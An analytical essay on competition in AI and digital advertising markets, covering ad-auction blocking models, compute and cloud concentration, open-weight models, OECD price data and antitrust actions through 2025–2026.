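Scarce ad space can protect advertisers as well as platforms. *Attention Oligopoly* (Prat and Valletti, 2021) models a market in which customers know the incumbent's product but hear of an entrant's only through an ad. Each platform that a customer uses auctions one ad aimed at that customer, and the winner pays the runner-up's bid. To block the entrant, the incumbent must win all of these auctions, because the entrant needs to win only one. The blocking condition given earlier, πm − πc > Jπc, follows from this.

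With the earlier profits of 100 and 40, the incumbent outbids the entrant's 40 if there is one platform, but blocking the entrant isn't worth the cost if there are two. The entrant still has to pay with two platforms. The incumbent has 60 of profit to protect and, if it won the first auction, could block the entrant by paying 40 in the second. It therefore bids 20 in the first, which the entrant must beat. With three platforms, blocking is so unprofitable that the incumbent doesn't compete for the first ad, and the entrant gets it for nothing. The platforms' combined revenue is 40 with one platform, 20 with two and zero with three.

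Two platforms therefore have a reason to merge. The merged company can sell one ad instead of two, the incumbent buys it, and revenue doubles. Customers lose the entrant's product even though neither platform charged them anything.

Market shares are a poor guide to this risk. If two platforms are the same size and everyone uses both, the entrant enters the market. If half the public uses only one and half uses only the other, the incumbent can block the entrant everywhere, even though the shares are the same. Prat and Valletti therefore argue that merger authorities need to know how many platforms each person uses.

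Some firms seem to advertise defensively. Well-known brands pay for search ads on their own names, even though a free link to their site would usually appear at the top. Prat and Valletti cite work by Simonov and colleagues, in which such an ad brought the brand only 1% to 4% more clicks but prevented a loss of 18% to 42% when a competitor would otherwise have taken the spot. This is good evidence that firms buy ads to keep customers, but weaker evidence that the ads keep new firms out of the market, because the competitor may be just as well established.

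### Do incumbents free-ride on each other's ads?

Gans adds his own result to this model. With prediction, he says, an incumbent benefits from the ads of incumbents in other product markets. Each incumbent therefore buys fewer ads, so the platform has less to gain from better prediction.

This appears in the slides without a derivation, and a simple version of the model gives the opposite result. In it, one platform shows each person one ad, and there are two products, strawberries and coffee. Without prediction, nobody knows who wants which, so an ad from the coffee incumbent also keeps the strawberry entrant from reaching whoever sees it. The strawberry incumbent can therefore free-ride, saving its money in the hope that the coffee company pays. With prediction, the coffee company has no reason to advertise to strawberry buyers, so the strawberry incumbent can no longer free-ride and must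 buy its own ads to keep the entrant out.

Gans's result must therefore rest on some further assumption about how the ads interact. Without that assumption, it shows only that platforms might hold back, not that they are likely to. Meta, for one, hasn't held back. The Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) reports a 7% rise in conversions (people who see an ad and then buy or sign up) for advertisers that use Meta's AI tools. The same tools led people to spend 8% more time on Facebook and 6% more on Instagram, which gives Meta more room for ads as well as better predictions.

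### From advertising to paid AI services

Many AI services charge their users instead of selling ads. A customer who pays for the prediction itself will pay more for a better one, as the strawberry shop would, so Athey and Gans's result mostly doesn't apply to these services. The result depends on a platform being able to make up for poor targeting with extra ads at no cost. The nearest equivalent in a paid service is to let a weak model attempt a task many times and keep the best answer, which only works if attempts are cheap and someone can easily tell which answer is best.

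Prat and Valletti's blocking condition also needs care when applied to AI, because an ad slot can go to only one firm, while an AI company can serve an incumbent and an entrant at the same time. To shut the entrant out, the incumbent would need an exclusive contract or first claim on limited computing capacity. Even without either, the price of AI may still keep small firms out. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, study a supplier that charges businesses one fee for access to AI and another for each use. The usage fee raises their costs, and the access fee reduces the number and variety of firms that can afford to enter. Capping one fee leads the supplier to raise the other.

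The work on data is easier to apply to AI assistants. A paid assistant that learns from its users' corrections is like the streaming service, and one that uses their conversations to work out how much each would pay is like the grocery store. The problem of separate sellers can also arise when an assistant needs several publishers' articles to answer one question.

Some AI services do sell ads, and the advertising models apply directly to those services. Two food companies in ChatGPT's advertising pilot told AdExchanger, a trade publication, that they could not yet target people who ask about a rival brand. If OpenAI allows this, well-known brands may start paying for ads next to questions about themselves, as they already do on search engines.

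## Foundation models: compute, distribution, open models and competition policy

ChatGPT and its rivals run on foundation models. To build one, a company needs data, thousands of specialised chips, people who know how to use them and a way to reach customers. A chip, unlike a dataset, can train only one company's model at a time. Trade could therefore in principle give every firm the same data, but it only moves computing power from one firm to another until somebody makes more chips.

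### The case for concentration

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide the cost of a foundation model into three parts. The developer trains a general model, which is the largest fixed expense, then spends a smaller sum adapting it to each use and a little more on every answer. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to develop Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Spending on computing for leading models had been roughly tripling every year.

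Costs like these favour large developers. Suppose that a model costs $1 billion to train, lasts a year and costs one cent per answer to run. A developer that sells 100 billion answers needs two cents for each to break even, while one that sells 10 billion needs eleven. If two developers have equally good models, competition pushes the price towards one cent, and neither recovers its training cost. Such a market may support only a few firms. Korinek and Vipra report that in late 2024 the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

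Data, compute and talent are the three main inputs in their account. They cite Gans's distinction between training data and input data, but they expect compute, rather than data, to remain a bottleneck. An estimate from early 2024 put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at 98%. Skilled researchers are also scarce, and they tend to prefer employers with enough computing power for the most advanced work, so a firm without enough chips may also struggle to hire them.

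Data and compute are also partly interchangeable. A developer that runs out of text can use computing power in place of collected data, either by having a model generate more text or by training it in a simulation. Data can replace compute too, when a smaller developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers and avoids much of the computing that went into producing them. The owner of the stronger model has the same reason to forbid this as an incumbent has to withhold its records, so Gans's question about trade in data applies to model answers as well.

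While Korinek and Vipra were writing, the market became less concentrated. Their first draft, in September 2023, described GPT-4 as having a large lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4, and people who compared answers from the two top-ranked models preferred the leader's only 55% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra are therefore forecasting concentration, and their forecast depends on training costs growing faster than the number of firms that can pay them.

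### When one company owns several stages

Vertical integration means that one firm owns several stages of supply, which in AI are chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Google has all four. Microsoft and Amazon own large clouds and have invested in model developers, Microsoft in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic.

In *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence (Gans, 2024/2026)*, Gans cautions about firms that operate in several of the markets he analyzes. This caution fits AI assistants well, because their users supply both input data and training data. But all of these markets are for data or predictions, and a company that also owns the cloud has a further advantage, because it can decide how much computing power its rivals get.

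*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper, examines a related danger that arises when a provider sells other firms access to its model and also sells its own application. The provider can favour its own application through the terms of access, without ever pricing below cost.

The provider gains from slowing a rival's access only if enough of the rival's customers switch to the provider's own tool. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the provider earns $10 a month in access fees from each customer of a rival's coding tool and $25 from each customer of its own. If it slows the rival's access and some of the rival's customers leave, it earns an extra $15 a month from each one who switches to its tool and loses $10 from each one who goes elsewhere. The slowdown therefore pays only if more than 40% of them switch to the provider's tool. That is quite likely if there is only one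 provider in the market, but if there are several, the rival can move its tool to another model, and the provider loses the fees without gaining the customers. The paper models a single dominant provider, though it acknowledges that three major ones were selling to businesses in April 2026.

In *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, Slawson worries that companies already dominant in chips, cloud computing or operating systems could withhold something AI developers need or block distribution of the developers' products. For example, a company that controls a phone's operating system can put its own assistant on the home screen, and an equally good rival may get few users because most people never look for it.

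Integration also has benefits. The separate owners of the weather feed and the till feed charged more in total than one owner of both would have, and separate owners of a cloud and a model can do the same. Barnett (2026) argues in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that partnerships between platforms and developers are most likely an efficient division of labour, in which platforms supply money and computing and developers build the models.

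This plausibly explains why the two sides sign. It is less informative about how the contract affects anyone else, since a contract can also be profitable because it keeps a third firm out. Korinek and Vipra note that OpenAI insisted that investors in its October 2024 funding round, including Nvidia, agree not to invest in its rivals. Anthropic, however, has taken money from both Amazon and Google, so a developer doesn't always end up dependent on one platform.

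### What entry and falling prices show

Recent figures on foundation models are more consistent with competition than with exclusion. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from June 2026, counts 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number of active text models rose from 22 to 453, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%.

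To measure quality, the OECD combined models' scores on common benchmarks into one index, using data from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It then compared this index with the price per token (a fragment of text) that developers charge for access to the model through the cloud. The OECD places a model on its AI Economic Frontier if it has the lowest price for its quality. The number of developers with a model on this frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and models typically stayed there for only a few months.

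This is good evidence that firms can enter and that early leaders didn't simply keep their lead. But the eight developers on the frontier may not all compete for the same customers, because the frontier runs from cheap, weak models to expensive, strong ones. A company that needs the strongest model may have only one or two to choose from.

Falling prices don't rule out market power either, because costs may fall faster. If a supplier's price drops from $10 to $2 while its cost drops from $9 to 50 cents, customers pay 80% less but the supplier's margin rises from $1 to $1.50. The OECD's index doesn't include costs. It also tracks the price per token, not the price per task, and AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more tokens per task. A customer who pays 80% less per token but uses ten times as many tokens pays twice as much in total.

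Market shares would help, but the OECD says they are hard to obtain, and it is not always clear what to count. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023 and Microsoft had 30%. Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's share was 39% if one counts by seller or 69% if one counts by model. Because Meta's open-weight model Llama was free, it had no share of spending, regardless of how many people used it.

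The stages that supply the developers look more concentrated. According to figures cited by the OECD, Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors in 2023, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* predicts that this part of the chain will stay concentrated. There is still some entry, since Google now designs chips that compete with Nvidia's.

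AI developers can compete with each other even when their suppliers have market power. If 47 developers all need chips from one company, their rivalry keeps their own margins low but doesn't lower the price of chips. Customers' savings would then come from better technology, and much of the profit would go to the chip maker.

### Fast followers and open models

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, doubt that the market for models will become concentrated. (A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two.) They list Gans's 2024 working paper among analyses that they say predate two important changes, the success of reinforcement learning and the release of cheap open-weight models nearly as good as the best.

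They first argue that training costs are small compared with the market. They guess that training GPT-5 cost $1 billion and that running OpenAI's models for its users cost perhaps $5 billion. OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025 was over $13 billion. The remaining $8 billion would pay for eight such models a year, but only if competition among eight companies didn't push prices down. Korinek and Vipra point out that published training costs tend to leave out the failed and experimental runs before the final one.

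Their second argument is that although the best model in the world is very expensive to train, followers can train an equally good one cheaply six months later. This is possible because better techniques halve the cost of training a model of given quality about every eight months, and because performance rises so slowly with computing power that a developer with much less of it is only slightly behind.

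GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train and came out in March 2023. At that rate of decline, an equally good model should have cost about $16 million by the end of 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek then reported training a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million. This figure excludes the research behind the model, but Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure excludes research too, and that others can now use what DeepSeek learned.

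Following the leading AI developers costs less the further behind a company is willing to stay. Suppose the leaders' spending continues to roughly triple every year, as in Korinek and Vipra's figures, while the cost of matching a given model halves every eight months. A follower that stays a year behind then needs about a ninth of the leader's training budget, and one that stays six months behind needs about a third. If the leader spends $1 billion today, the six-month follower spends about $340 million. Two years later, the leader spends about $9.5 billion and the follower about $3.2 billion. DeepSeek's result suggests that a clever follower can spend less than this, but staying six months behind may still soon cost more than a small company can raise.

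Fast followers also shorten the time in which a leader can earn back its costs. If a $1 billion model brings in $200 million a month above running costs until rivals match it, the developer needs a five-month lead to break even. If rivals catch up sooner, developers with income from search or cloud computing can survive the loss more easily than those without. Goldstein and Salib accept part of this point, arguing that a little market power may be useful because a company that can't profit from an advance has less reason to fund it.

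In December 2026 the best open-weight models, which came from Chinese developers, were still some months behind the best models on sale. This broadly fits Goldstein and Salib's account. As with the two strawberry forecasts, a free model limits what the leader can charge to the value of its extra quality, plus whatever the customer saves on running costs. That extra quality may be worth nothing for summarising a memo, but when only the leading models can finish a difficult programming job, the free model doesn't limit their price. The gap between released models understates the leading developers' advantage, because they also have stronger models that they haven't released. The OECD warns that a developer could give such models only to selected firms, which would favour large incumbents in cloud computing, cybersecurity or finance.

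Open weights also don't provide the computers to run a model or the customers to use it. Many companies can host the same open model and compete on price, but they have to rent or buy chips first. The supply of open models depends on developers' willingness to give them away. Meta could afford to release Llama because it earns its money from advertising, but its licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which kept Llama from Meta's largest rivals.

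Goldstein and Salib's third argument is about data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Progress then depends more on engineers who can build good practice environments than on records of what users did. If so, a company with few users is at less of a disadvantage than Hagiu and Wright's model of learning from customers suggests.

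Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much programming. Users' data should still matter where quality is a matter of taste or depends on facts that only a customer has. Silicon Continent says that developers may learn from customers in coding but probably cannot in machine-tool manufacturing, where customers keep control of their own data. Reinforcement learning also takes a great deal of computing power, so chips partly replace data as a barrier to entry.

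Gans never predicted a monopoly, and his 2026 additions on compute and open models answer some of Goldstein and Salib's criticism. But if developers can generate most of their training data in practice environments, the trade in data is less important for general-purpose models than he suggests, even with those additions. It remains central for the strawberry forecaster, because simulations cannot reproduce a rival's sales records. The gap Kasy sees between Gans's textbook and the technology also matters more for general-purpose models.

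### Competition policy

Competition authorities began examining these markets early. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. That July the American, British and EU authorities issued a joint statement about control of chips and other inputs, large companies extending their power into AI, and partnerships.

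Competition authorities have rarely blocked AI deals. FTC staff reported in January 2025 that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and could give the cloud companies access to developers' confidential information. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had not become control. The US Department of Justice investigated Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a start-up whose software helps customers get more work out of their processors. The European Commission approved the purchase in December 2024.

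Some deals resemble mergers even though neither company buys the other. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licence to its technology. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority treated this as a merger, which is a useful precedent, but allowed it because Inflection was a weak competitor. That reasoning is risky in a young market, because a company that looks weak now may become a strong competitor later.

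Authorities have gone further on default placement. The September 2025 decision in the Google search case requires Google to share data and bars it from exclusive contracts for distributing its search engine or its Gemini assistant. But Google may still pay for placement, and an incumbent with profits to protect can usually outbid an entrant. In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating a Meta policy that could shut other companies' AI assistants out of WhatsApp, which many Europeans use every day.

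There is little agreement on how much more to do. Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t* says that several years of investigation have found neither durable market power nor demonstrable harm. That is true of foundation models, but a few years is a short time to show that market power is durable. Goldstein and Salib would do nothing for now and especially oppose price regulation. The OECD warns that early intervention may discourage innovation, while late intervention may come after the market has become hard to open. It recommends wider access to data, compute and skills, interoperable systems, and closer scrutiny of acquisitions and partnerships.

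Mandating access to compute is harder than mandating access to data, because giving scarce chips to one developer takes them from another. A regulator could avoid choosing who gets the chips by requiring a cloud company to offer rivals the same terms as its own AI division. But to enforce that rule, the regulator has to know what terms the company gives itself.

In his October 2024 slides, Gans observed that nobody had developed new instruments or policy approaches beyond the standard antitrust tools. The EU and Britain do have newer laws that let them set rules for large digital companies in advance, but legislators wrote these mainly with search engines, app stores and social networks in mind. When the CMA brought Google's search business under the British regime in October 2025, it included the AI summaries in search results but not the Gemini assistant.
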